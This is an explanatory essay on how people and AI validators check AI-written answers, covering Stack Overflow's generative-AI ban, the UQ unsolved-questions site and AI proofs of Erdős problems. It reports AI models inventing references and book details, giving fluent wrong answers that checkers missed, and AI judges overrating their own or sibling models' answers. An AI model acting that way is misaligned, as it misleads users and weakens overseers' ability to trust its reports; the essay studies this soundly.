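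| An answer mentions a replaced RFC | Somebody updated the reference | 5.7% | Haoxiang Zhang and colleagues |
| Android security code is insecure | Somebody made it secure within seven years | 1.3% | Jallow and Bugiel |

Sheikhaei, Tian and Wang (2023) read 1,221 comments on 384 answers for *A Study of Update Request Comments in Stack Overflow Answer Posts*. About half of the comments asked for some kind of update. These included requests for more detail, which are easier to satisfy than bug reports. People addressed 55.3% of the update requests within a day and only about another 8% during the rest of the year, so a request not addressed on the first day will probably remain unaddressed. Votes on comments did not distinguish update requests from other remarks.

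Repairs of obsolete answers took 119 days on average. Jallow and Bugiel could still trace 687 of the insecure snippets from the 2017 Android study, and the 1.3% in the last row is 9 of those 687. They suspect too few readers know enough cryptography to find and fix such code.

The first two rows cover faults that somebody had pointed out, while the other three include faults that perhaps nobody noticed, so the lower figures combine failures to notice with failures to repair. The pattern is still plausible, because an asker notices a missing explanation at once but may not notice a weak cipher, which still encrypts and decrypts correctly.

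Some papers give a much lower figure for comments in general. *Towards Better Answers* states that only 4.6% of answers are edited after any comment, and *RAG-Reflect* (2026) states that about 5% of comments asking for improvements lead to an edit. Both figures seem to come from Soni and Nadi's *Analyzing comment-induced updates on Stack Overflow* (2019), but one is a share of answers and the other a share of comments. Both are hard to reconcile with the 63.5% in the table, unless people settle many requests by replying in the comments without editing the answer.

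A competing answer can correct a mistake that an edit does not. Chen and colleagues describe a question about simple text encryption in Java, where the accepted answer, from 2011, recommended DES, an insecure method. Commenters pointed out the weakness, and in 2013 somebody posted a secure alternative. The researchers found few such cases, though, and a correction in one thread doesn't fix copies of the same code in other threads. Their largest group of insecure near-copies had 32 answers, all about encrypted connections. One answer included a warning against using the code in a finished product, six had a comment about the vulnerability, and the other 25 had no warning. Askers had accepted 13 of the 32.

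## Stack Overflow after ChatGPT: more to check and fewer people to check it

The faulty answers described so far came mostly from people, who can write only a limited number a day. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, anyone could paste a Stack Overflow question into it and post the reply a minute later. Users posted thousands of these answers within days. On Monday 5 December, after consulting the company, the volunteer moderators who had been on the site over the weekend banned ChatGPT answers.

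The moderators called the ban temporary because they did not think a few people had the right to impose a permanent rule on everyone. It was still in force on 29 July 2026. By then it covered all use of generative AI, even to reword an answer a person had written, and exempted only text on users' own profiles.

### Why the moderators banned AI answers

Stack Overflow's *Policy* on generative AI gives the moderators' reasoning in full. ChatGPT's answers were very easy to produce, and many of the people posting them had neither the expertise nor the willingness to check them first. A high proportion of the answers were wrong but typically looked as if they might be right, so somebody who knew the subject often had to read an answer in detail to establish that it was bad. There were so many of these answers that they had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who maintain quality on the site.

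Some wrong answers are easy to refute. In an example from *SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT recommends the command `git delete commit` for undoing a change in Git, a program that tracks versions of code. The command does not exist, so anyone who types it gets an error.

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder case. A programmer wrote that the file upload area of a web page was not working, and included the code. ChatGPT's answer included how to locate the file and set its path. This is sensible advice for some failed uploads, but the solution was to give the page's file field an appropriate identifier. A reader can't be sure that ChatGPT's answer won't fix the upload without finding the real fault, which means solving the problem themselves.

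The moderators concluded that they had to reduce the number of posts and deal with users instead of individual answers, since suspending a user also prevents further answers, while refuting an answer removes only that one. The sanctions apply even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable, so a moderator only has to decide whether an AI wrote the code, not whether it is right.

Moderators can also misjudge whether an AI wrote an answer. When Kabir and colleagues showed people a ChatGPT answer and a human one, participants correctly identified ChatGPT's about 81% of the time, mainly by its style and length. A moderator's task is harder because nobody has told them that exactly one of two posts came from a machine. Ma and colleagues trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's answers, and moderators took down 47 posts that it flagged. The removals show that the moderators also suspected these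 posts, but not that an AI had written all 47.

### The strike of 2023

The ban soon led to a conflict between the moderators and the company. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025), in *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, reconstructed it from 2,070 messages on Meta Stack Exchange and interviews with 14 users, moderators and employees. On 29 May 2023 the company privately asked moderators across its network to stop flagging AI content. The next day it published a policy that conflicted with those instructions. Moderators organised a strike in a private chat group and made it public with a petition on 5 June. Two days later, the chief executive angered contributors further by pushing to end the "data dump", a free archive of everything people had written on the sites.

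When the moderators went on strike, spam and unreviewed posts quickly piled up, especially on large sites such as Stack Overflow. The software had not changed and readers could still vote, so the strike showed how much the site depended on a small group of volunteers.

AI was only part of the dispute. In 2019 the company had removed a well-known moderator without warning, and several others had resigned in protest. One former moderator told Wu and colleagues that he did not think the same AI problem would have caused a strike in 2015, before people had lost trust in the company. The strike is therefore poor evidence of how much volunteers minded checking AI output, because they objected at least as much to the company changing the rules without asking them.

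Stack Overflow still bans AI-generated content. The company lets each site on its network decide whether to allow it, and where it is allowed, users must cite it as a source and not present it as their own work. Some contributors have moved to other networks, such as Codidact.

### What twelve programmers missed

The moderators had acted on what they saw in the first few days. Kabir and colleagues later measured how often ChatGPT was wrong and how well people spotted the errors. They gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The sample balanced popular and obscure questions, questions from before and after ChatGPT's release, and questions about concepts, methods and bugs. The researchers compared the replies, sentence by sentence, with the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources.

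The study found at least one error in 52% of ChatGPT's replies. The most common error, which appeared in 54% of the wrong replies, was misunderstanding the question. Among the code errors, 48% were logic errors and only 2% were syntax errors, which a computer reports at once.

ChatGPT was also wrong more often on questions where a crowd was least likely to notice. It made errors in 58% of its replies to obscure questions, which averaged 42 views, and in 45% of its replies to popular ones, which averaged almost 29,000.

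The study can't show that ChatGPT was less reliable than people, because the researchers used the accepted answers as a reference and did not report how many of those were wrong. It does give a rough idea of how long careful checking takes. The labelling took about 216 hours, or 25 minutes per reply, although this included designing the categories and judging qualities such as wordiness.

For the second part of the study, the researchers recruited 12 programmers, 11 of them students. They chose eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. For each question, participants rated ChatGPT's answer and a human one, shown in random order with identical formatting. Participants could search the web, read documentation and run code, but they could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each covered about five questions in 20 minutes, or roughly two minutes per answer.

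The 12 participants failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers. All of them tried out part of at least one answer. Ten also looked for flaws in the reasoning, seven looked up unfamiliar terms, and four compared the two answers. They often missed errors that they could find only by running the code or reading long documentation.

Seven participants said that ChatGPT's clear, thorough explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between unfamiliarity with the topic and failing to notice errors. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed such a link.

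More readers would not necessarily have caught the rest. If an explanation's fluency persuades one reader, it will probably persuade others too, so people who check it independently can miss the same errors.

Two minutes is not long. A programmer who needs the code to work would presumably try harder, but a volunteer with hundreds of posts to review may not.

### What changes when the model is better

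The 52% error rate dates from 2023 and applies to GPT-3.5, which is now several generations out of date. Programmers now use agents that run the code they write and fix errors before anybody else sees it, and the best models can solve some research problems in mathematics. The moderators' text still gives a low rate of correct answers as the main reason for the ban, but it cites no figures, and that reason now needs new evidence.

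A reader who trusts the answers that pass checking gains a lot from a better model. If checkers approve every correct answer and 39% of the wrong ones, 70% of the approved answers are correct when 52 of 100 answers are wrong, and 98% are correct when only 5 are wrong. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the errors a better model still makes are likely to be harder to spot.

Volunteers have to read the correct answers to find the wrong ones, so their workload hardly depends on the error rate. If each answer takes 25 minutes to check and they catch every error, they find a wrong answer every 48 minutes when 52% are wrong. When 5% are wrong, it takes them more than eight hours to find one. Few people will volunteer for that, and those who do may start approving answers without reading them.

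A better model therefore weakens the claim that AI answers harm the site, but not the claim that there are too many of them to check. As models improve, the site could at some point reasonably stop checking every answer and rely on the model's record, as readers do with an author who is nearly always right. If AI answers became more accurate than human ones, the ban would keep out the better answers. The best remaining argument for the ban would then be that people who want an AI's answer can get it themselves, which MathOverflow also argues.

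### Questions before and after ChatGPT

While the supply of possible answers grew, people asked far fewer questions on the site. *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, gives monthly counts from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the network's records. New questions peaked at about 207,000 in March 2014. There were 1,072 in June 2026 and 1,304 in July.

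| Period | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the busiest year) | 2,180,000 |
| 2018 | 1,880,000 |
| 2020 | 1,850,000 |
| 2022 | 1,340,000 |
| 2023 | 790,000 |
| 2024 | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 110,000 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,000 |

The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow was falling well before ChatGPT, by an average of 8% a year from 2016 to 2022. If it had kept falling at that rate, people would have asked about a million questions in 2025. They asked 110,000, roughly 90% fewer.

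Part of the earlier decline may have come from the site's own quality control. Huxiu dates the turning point to 2014, when Stack Overflow began closing duplicate and substandard questions more aggressively. It cites a 2022 study of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation. Measures that keep a site's answers reliable can therefore drive away people who might later have helped check them. Competition also played a part. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, around 2020 developers began moving to chat groups on Discord and Telegram, where asking a question was much less formal.

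The timing and size of the later fall suggest that AI caused it, but Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found no evidence of a decline in developer communities on Reddit. They suggest that social ties between members protected those communities. If so, AI does the most damage to sites that people visit only for answers.

### Who is left to check

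Fewer questions need not mean worse checking, since there is also less to check. Sun (2026), in *When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation*, separates the two effects in a mathematical model. Each contributor can deal with at most one question at a time, so the chance that a question reaches somebody who could answer it is

min(1, contributors ÷ questions).

With 800 contributors and 1,000 questions, a question has an 80% chance of reaching someone. If AI takes away half the questions and a quarter of the contributors, 600 people remain for 500 questions, and every question reaches someone. If only 300 contributors remain for those 500 questions, the chance drops to 60%. In Sun's model, when contributors are already scarce, a fall in both the number of questions and the share that get answered is a sign that contributors are leaving too. The model is about answering questions,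 but the same arithmetic applies to reading other people's answers.

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland looked for such departures on Stack Overflow. According to Huxiu, he followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that high-reputation users began leaving faster in 2022. Their departure rate gradually caught up with that of low-reputation users, who had always been more likely to leave. Ching explains this by what he calls "signal compression", meaning that expertise earns less recognition once anybody can produce an expert-looking answer with AI. In TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'*, he puts the contributor's reasoning as "Why should I make an effort to share my expertise and participate?"

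The departures matter because the people who left had the knowledge to find subtle faults and enough points to edit answers without review. It is less certain why they left. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it cannot explain departures earlier that year, and posting records don't show why people stopped.

INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* reports that Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting on Stack Overflow fell among users at every level of experience, not just experts.

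In a paper posted in August 2026, Du and colleagues studied how newcomers become regular contributors. According to SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026), the researchers followed seven smaller Stack Exchange sites from 2016 to 2025. They expected ChatGPT to have the largest effect on sites about code, where AI can easily produce answers and users can easily test them, and the smallest on sites about practical experience.

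| Sites | Newcomers active after a year, before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Fall in overall activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | About 80% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | 30–50% |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | About 40% |

Relative to its starting level, the share of newcomers who stayed fell by nearly half on the two sites about code, by 24% on the science sites, and by 26% on Cooking and Travel. Du and colleagues see a gradient across the three groups, which appears in percentage points but not in these relative declines. The evidence that code is a special case is therefore stronger than the evidence for a steady gradient.

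Retention among regulars on the two code sites fell from 57.7% to 54.1%, which was not a significant change. This does not contradict Ching, who studied a different site and classed people by reputation instead of activity. The group of regulars still shrank, because even at the earlier retention rate a site loses many regulars, and there were no longer enough newcomers to replace them. The connected core of the Data Science site shrank from 70 users in 2019 to four in 2024, though some of that decline came before ChatGPT.

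The median wait for a first answer also grew, by two to five hours in all three groups. By Sun's reasoning, a longer wait on a less active site suggests a shortage of people. The remaining questions may also be harder. Neha Sharma's research, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, found that many routine questions seemed to have moved from Stack Overflow to AI tools, while more novel problems still needed human expertise. If mainly hard questions remain, each check requires more knowledge than before.

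### The company's reply

On 29 October 2026, Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community responded to predictions that the site would disappear. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company argues that people who make such predictions mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for the loss of that knowledge. Its public site is now only one part of its business, and AI developers use the site's answers to train and improve their models. The company has also opened a separate exchange for AI agents. It says developers now ask more advanced questions and come to the site to verify what an AI has told them.

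Stack Overflow's own survey gives some support for the last point. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions, and 16%, a smaller share than a year earlier, said they visited more to check the sources of AI answers. Respondents probably use the site more than other programmers do, so both figures may make its position look better than it is.

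These visitors are checking AI answers, but mostly against an archive that few people now update. Many of its older answers recommend obsolete or insecure code. Their checking is also private. A programmer who compares an AI's answer with an old thread may well catch a mistake, but unless they post a correction, the next person who gets the same answer has to catch the mistake themselves.

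## UQ: experts invited to check AI answers to unsolved questions

UQ, short for "Unsolved Questions", is a website where people can check AI answers in public. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the site an "AI-native mirror of Stack Exchange". It collects questions that nobody on Stack Exchange has answered, and AI models write answers to them. A validator, an AI procedure that judges an answer without access to a known correct one, discards most of these answers. Experts, including the people who asked the questions, can then review the rest.

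Most of these answers could not have been posted on the sites the questions came from, because 343 of UQ's 500 questions come from MathOverflow, Mathematics and Science Fiction & Fantasy, three Stack Exchange sites that do not accept AI-generated answers.

### Choosing 500 questions from three million

Nie and colleagues started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites. Fixed rules removed nearly 99% of them. A question had to be at least two years old and have no answers at all. It also needed a minimum number of views (200 to 2,000, depending on the site) and votes (5 to 75). The researchers dropped questions with "why" in the title, because answers to them are often hard to mark right or wrong. This left 33,916 questions.

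GPT-4o then tried to answer each one, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, estimated how likely the answer was to be correct and how likely an expert was to solve the question. A question stayed in the set if these estimates averaged no more than 40% and 70% respectively, and if o4-mini rated it clear, answerable and objective all three times. That left 7,685 questions, from which people selected the final 500. On the busiest sites they mostly took the questions with the most votes, including the top 200 from MathOverflow.

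The resulting collection is mostly hard mathematics, but it also includes a question about the first overland road from Sweden to Finland and requests to identify half-remembered science fiction stories. Some questions may be unanswered only because nobody tried very hard. The researchers solved one by identifying a 1971 comic strip about astronauts on a moon of Jupiter, and a Stack Exchange user solved another.

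### Three checks before a person looks

The validator examines each answer in three stages, and an answer that fails one stage does not reach the next.

The first stage, cycle consistency, tests whether the answer addresses the question. A model generates a likely question from the answer alone, then compares it with the real one. For example, if someone asks when a bridge opened and the answer describes how engineers built it, the model would generate "How did engineers build the bridge?", and the mismatch would count against the answer.

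The second stage is a fact and logic check. The model looks for false statements, wrong calculations and faulty reasoning, with instructions to give unclear statements the benefit of the doubt. In the third stage, the correctness check, the model works out at least part of a solution itself and compares this with the answer. The instructions for this stage are much stricter, and the model must reject an answer that is partial or just states that the problem is open.

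At each stage the model gives three verdicts, and the answer passes only if all three accept it. Nie and colleagues tried two ways to get several verdicts from one model. In repeated sampling, the model judges the answer afresh each time. In iterated reflection, it sees its earlier verdict and reconsiders. In the two full records they published, both of which use iterated reflection, the model confirmed its first verdict twice. Three verdicts obtained this way are weaker evidence than the opinions of three separate readers.

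The validator can find real mathematical errors. OpenAI's o3 wrote a proof that assumed any bounded continuous function can be approximated, equally well everywhere, by functions that are zero outside a limited region. The validator, which also ran on o3, pointed out that this fails for the constant function 1 on the number line, because far enough out the approximating function is 0 and the error is 1. A reader can confirm this objection in seconds without following the rest of the proof.

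The researchers wanted one procedure for every subject, so the validator does not run code or use a proof checker such as Lean. It also does not search the web, which turned out to matter a lot.

### How good the approvals were

Measuring precision and recall requires questions with known answers, so the researchers used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection that experts wrote to be very hard for AI models. Five models answered 100 questions each, and the validators judged the answers without seeing the solutions.

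| Validator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simply asked if the answer is correct | 21.6% | 13.3% | 90.8% |
| o3, simply asked if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78.5% |
| o3, correctness check only | 70.6% | 22.0% | 50.0% |
| Five models, correctness check, majority vote | 45.0% | 18.0% | 90.8% |
| o3, three stages, one verdict at each | 75.4% | 24.0% | 42.0% |
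| o3, three stages, three verdicts at each | 81.7% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| o3, three stages, five verdicts at each | 81.5% | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, three verdicts at each, both must approve | 85.4% | 40.0% | 24.6% |

The percentages imply that 65 of the 500 answers were correct. The best validator, in the last row, approved 40 answers, of which only 16 were correct, and rejected the other 49 correct answers. The accuracy column overstates its performance, because a validator that rejected every answer would have been right 87% of the time. Claude approved 445 answers, and its precision was barely higher than if it had approved them all.

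Requiring more approvals did not reliably improve precision. With three verdicts at each stage, o3 approved 22 correct answers and 49 wrong ones. With five, it approved 16 correct answers and 45 wrong ones. The stricter version approved about a quarter fewer correct answers but only 8% fewer wrong ones, so precision fell.

With numbers this small, the fall could be chance, but extra verdicts from o3 may not help much anyway. A wrong answer that has already passed three verdicts at every stage will probably pass two more, because o3 is likely to repeat the same mistake. Requiring a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to approve as well raised precision from 31% to 40%, perhaps because the two models miss partly different errors. But a majority vote among five models, some of them weak judges, had a precision of only 18%.

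Strict rules have worked better elsewhere. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reported significant improvements from checking a proof several times and rejecting it if any check flags an error. This helps when the main problem is that a single check misses errors, but it helps less when the checker also finds fault with correct answers, as o3 did here.

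The 40% precision applies only to this mix of correct and wrong answers. At the same approval rates (25% of correct answers and 5.5% of wrong ones), precision would have been 82% if half of the answers had been correct, and about 8% if only 2% had been. For questions that nobody has answered in years, the share of correct answers may well be closer to 2% than to half.

### Is judging easier than answering?

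UQ relies on the idea that a model can judge answers it could not have produced. Nie and colleagues call this the generator-validator gap. o3 answered about 20% of the exam questions correctly, but about 65% of its verdicts on other models' answers to them were correct.

These two figures are not directly comparable, because a random yes-or-no verdict would be right half the time, while a guess at a hard exam question is almost never right. Better evidence for the gap is that verdict accuracy rose faster than answer accuracy from o3-mini to o4-mini to o3, though the trend was noisier when the researchers added two more models. Even when simply asked whether an answer was correct, o3 approved 78% of the correct answers and about 45% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts were informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3 but was worse at judging answers.

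The researchers also tried the validators on 30 Stack Exchange questions that had answers, and the results followed a similar pattern. This is some evidence that the exam results carry over to UQ, although 30 questions is a small sample and accepted answers on Stack Exchange are not always correct.

Models were also biased judges of their own work. For each pair of models, the researchers compared the share of answers that the judge approved with the share that were correct. Gemini overrated its own answers most. OpenAI's models overrated their own answers and one another's, and Claude overrated every model's. A stronger model was less biased, but still biased. The full three-stage procedure with o3 removed most of the overrating, including the preference for other OpenAI models, so a careful procedure can reduce this bias without using a different model.

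Weak validators did not even rank the models reliably. When six validators ranked five models, four of the models came first in at least one ranking. The strongest validator's ranking matched the true one, but without known answers nobody can tell which validator's ranking is right. UQ therefore ranks models by how many of their answers people have verified.

### Ten questions out of 91

Eight models each answered all 500 questions, and the o3 validator approved 193 of the 4,000 answers, covering 144 questions. By 22 September 2025, people had checked answers to 91 of those questions and found a correct answer to 10, or 11%. Six of the 10 were in mathematics, and the others were in physics, statistics, programming and the history of computing.

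The 11% probably understates the validator's precision. Reviewers settled the wrong answers first, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than to confirm that it is right. The share of all 144 questions with a correct answer would be 7% if none of the 53 unchecked questions had one, and 44% if all of them did.

The validator cut the reviewers' reading by 95%, but they still had to examine about nine questions for each one that a model had solved. If the validator's recall was the same as on the exam questions, it also rejected roughly 20 correct answers, compared with the 11 that reviewers confirmed (two of which answered the same question).

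The results also suggest that an o3 validator might be more likely to accept o3's mistakes than other models' mistakes. People checked 71 answers by o3 and o3-pro, a version of o3 that spends longer on each question, and found 5 correct, compared with 6 of the 35 they checked from other models. The difference could easily be due to chance, and people did not choose at random which answers to check.

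An earlier trial with 25 questions appears more favorable, but agreement was easy to reach because nearly all the answers were wrong. Human reviewers and the validator both rejected every answer by three of the four models tested. The validator approved three answers by the fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reviewers found only one of them correct.

### What the reviewers found

Invented references were a common fault that the validator missed. In one case, a MathOverflow user asked which mathematical structure corresponds to a technique in computability theory, the study of what computers can and cannot calculate. o3-pro gave a confident, detailed answer that cited a paper in a 1994 volume of the *Proceedings of the American Mathematical Society*. A reviewer checked the journal's table of contents and found that the paper did not exist.

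Anyone with a web browser could have done this in a minute or two, without knowing the subject. An AI system with web access could do it too, so this is a weakness of the 2025 design, not of AI checking in general. But checking references does not settle whether an argument is right or wrong. The reviewer judged the answer "incorrect" and mentioned only the reference.

Some answers failed because they contained no solution. A user asked whether there is a faster way to do a certain matrix calculation, and o4-mini replied at length that nobody knows one. The reviewer called this "a long winded way of saying 'I don't know.'" The validator had approved it, despite instructions to reject such answers.

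Another reviewer accepted an answer of the same kind. The question was whether a certain sequence of ever larger sets of numbers keeps growing forever, and o3-pro replied that this was an open problem. The person who asked it thought the answer was correct and a useful summary, but noted that much of it had already appeared in comments. UQ recorded it as "Correct (Borderline)". The count of 10 therefore depends partly on whether a reviewer wanted a solution or an accurate account of what is known.

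Some of the approvals were also provisional. The person who asked the statistics question thought the answer looked correct at first glance and planned to check the details later. A doctoral student on the UQ team found the approach sound but thought the answer might contain minor errors. The same student approved o3-pro's evaluation of a difficult integral, also as a borderline case. That answer treats two cosines as positive at a point where both equal −1. The slip is harmless because their product is 1 either way, but the written verdict does not mention it.

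In one case the reviewers' standard was arguably too strict. Asked to identify a story about a man who wakes up in a ruined America, o3-pro named Wilson Tucker's *The Year of the Quiet Sun* but made up details about the book's length and publication. The UQ team posted the answer on Science Fiction & Fantasy, and the site removed it. Somebody then posted an answer that cited the AI's and named the same book, and the asker accepted it. UQ counts the AI's answer as incorrect.

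### Why would an expert review an AI's answer?

On UQ, reviewers rate an answer's correctness and their own confidence, and each review appears beside the answer. Nie and colleagues expected two main incentives. Reviewers would get public credit, perhaps with a badge, and teachers and students would learn from finding mistakes in AI answers. They also invited the original askers to check the answers, and in the acknowledgements they thank 24 people for doing so.

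The original asker is in some ways an ideal checker, because they have a reason to care and often know enough to follow the answer. But every question was at least two years old when the researchers selected it, so the asker may have lost interest or left the site. Students can learn from tracking down a false reference, but they are less likely to find a subtle gap in a proof. The researchers expected early participants to include more AI enthusiasts than subject experts.

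UQ also lacks part of the correction loop. On MathOverflow, Derek Holt replied within two hours to the comment on his chains of groups. On UQ, a developer can submit an answer from a newer model, but the researchers describe no step in which a faulty answer's author repairs it. A reviewer who finds a gap has nobody to discuss it with, and so loses one of the usual rewards of criticising somebody's mathematics.

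### UQ since 2025, and newer models

In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page listed 500 questions and 10 solved ones, the same totals as in September 2025. Its most recent news item was the paper's release in August 2025. The page doesn't say how many reviewers there are, but the unchanged totals suggest that few experts have taken part since the first round.

The validator had approved GPT-5's answers to 88 questions, more than for any other model, but the site credited GPT-5 with no solved questions. Reviewers could have rejected the answers, or nobody had read them. The second explanation is plausible, since UQ still marked an answer that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on 1 August 2025 as "Needs Human Verification" ten months later. The newest models are missing from the leaderboard, so UQ's low scores don't show what AI can do now.

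Newer models have solved open problems elsewhere. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two people used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a conjecture from 2019. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting could solve it too. One of the two mathematicians who posed the conjecture plans to write up the solution for publication, which gives him a much stronger reason to check it than a badge would. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveyed papers that made substantial use of AI and found 717 named open problems in them. Of these, 103 remained open and 93 were partly solved. These figures don't give a success rate, because people are more likely to write papers about successes.

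*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 82 unsolved problems from the research literature in mathematics and theoretical physics, chosen for having solutions that are comparatively easy to check. Four AI models judged every solution, and on average they rated 14% of GPT-6 Astra's solutions as complete. No other model averaged more than about 7%.

The four judges agreed that Astra was the best but differed on how many problems it had solved. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 15 of its solutions, Kimi K3 accepted 13, and GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max accepted 9 each. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the most solutions from both OpenAI models and the fewest from each of the five models from other companies. This looks like the bias towards sibling models that Nie and colleagues measured a year earlier. But GPT-5.6 Sol may have been the best judge, recognising correct solutions that the others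 rejected and finding errors that they missed. The AI verdicts alone cannot show which explanation is right.

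## The Erdős Problems site: an open forum checking AI proofs

UQ had plenty of AI answers but few experts to read them, whereas the Erdős Problems website already had a community of interested readers when people began posting AI proofs there. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, many easy to state and some with cash prizes. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started collecting them in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved.

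Each problem has its own page, where Bloom states the problem, summarises what people have proved and cites the papers. A typical page, Bloom's *Erdős Problem #143*, also has fields for whether a formal version of the statement exists, who is working on the problem and who thinks it looks tractable. In August 2025 Bloom added discussion threads to the pages.

The threads work much like MathOverflow at its best. In November 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress on Problem 1102. Later that day Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, replied that he had found a flaw. After some back and forth, Tao accepted that the argument was right. Van Doorn had worked out the argument without AI, so he could defend it himself.

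*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a surge of AI work on the problems that autumn led Tao to start a public wiki tracking AI contributions. Others can also edit the source of each page's status label, but Bloom decides whether the page appears as solved or open. In a February discussion among Lean users, Bloom (2026) called that decision partly a matter of taste, for instance when somebody has proved a claim only for large numbers.

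Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, gives the database's counts for 17 October 2026:

| Status | Problems | With a solution in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 336 | 183 |
| Disproved | 139 | 97 |
| Solved in some other way | 101 | 33 |
| Completely open | 593 | |
| Open, but a single counterexample could disprove it | 25 | |
| Open, but a single example could prove it | 7 | |
| Solved except for a finite computation | 8 | |
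| Wholly or partly beyond the standard axioms of set theory | 12 | |
| All | 1,221 | 318 |

The last column includes five Lean solutions to problems that the database still lists as unresolved, because contributors can record a solution before anyone has reviewed it. The share of resolved problems has risen from 35.5% to 47.2% since the Willems series began, though some of the newly resolved problems had old solutions that somebody rediscovered.

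### Problem 728: a valid proof of an unclear statement

Problem 728 is about factorials, where *n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n*. It asks how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. For example, *a* = 7, *b* = 5 and *n* = 10 work, because 10! × 2! is 12 times 7! × 5!. If *a* is 8 instead, the ratio is 4.5, which isn't a whole number, so the condition fails.

Without further conditions, the question is trivial. If *b* = *n*, both products equal *a*! *n*!, and *a* + *b* − *n* equals *a*, which can be as large as one likes. Erdős presumably did not mean to allow this, but the website's wording did not make clear which cases he meant.

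On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced a solution to Erdős Problem #728. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, had used it to produce a formal proof in Lean. Sothanaphan (2026) reports in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that forum participants noticed that the problem's statement was vague and that Barreto's proof settled only one reading of it. They agreed on what the problem should be and classed his proof as a partial result.

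The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the version they had agreed on, and the reply was yes. On 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version. Some participants thought a person had supplied a key observation, which would have meant AI had not solved the problem on its own. Barreto explained that no one had supplied it, and Tao vouched for this.

The final theorem requires *a* and *b* to lie between *εn* and (1 − *ε*)*n* for some fixed *ε* between 0 and 1/2, which excludes the trivial case. For any constants 0 < *C*₁ < *C*₂, it gives infinitely many solutions in which *a* + *b* − *n* is between *C*₁ log *n* and *C*₂ log *n*.

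The proof sets *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*. The task is then to find an *m* for which C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*), where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* things from *x*. This means that every prime must divide C(2*m*, *m*) at least as many times as it divides C(*m* + *k*, *k*). By a classical theorem, the number of times a prime *p* divides C(2*m*, *m*) equals the number of carries when adding *m* to itself in base *p*. For instance, 5 is 101 in binary, and adding 101 to itself takes two carries, so 2 divides C(10, 5) = 252 exactly twice. A counting argument shows that between any large number *M* and 2*M*, some *m* produces enough carries for all the relevant primes at once.

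A participant called KoishiChan then searched for an earlier solution. KoishiChan had often found one for problems that AI had supposedly solved, but found none this time. Forum participants also asked Carl Pomerance, who had published related work in 2015. He replied on 11 January that he could get a similar result by modifying his old argument, and wrote it up. The theorem was apparently new, but Pomerance could probably have proved it if somebody had asked him earlier.

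Volunteers also made the proof readable. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify it, and Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, used ChatGPT to turn the Lean code into ordinary mathematics. He checked the result by hand to the standard he would want for a journal submission. Within about three weeks, forum members had clarified the question, searched the literature and produced a readable version of the proof.

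### When the answer already exists

Other AI solutions turned out to have been published already. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University started browsing the site, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI used GPT-5 to search for published solutions to problems listed as open, and it found solutions to ten. The search was useful, but OpenAI staff announced the results on social media in a way that made the solutions sound new, and Bloom publicly corrected them.

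The misunderstanding was partly about the word "open". On the site, it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*).

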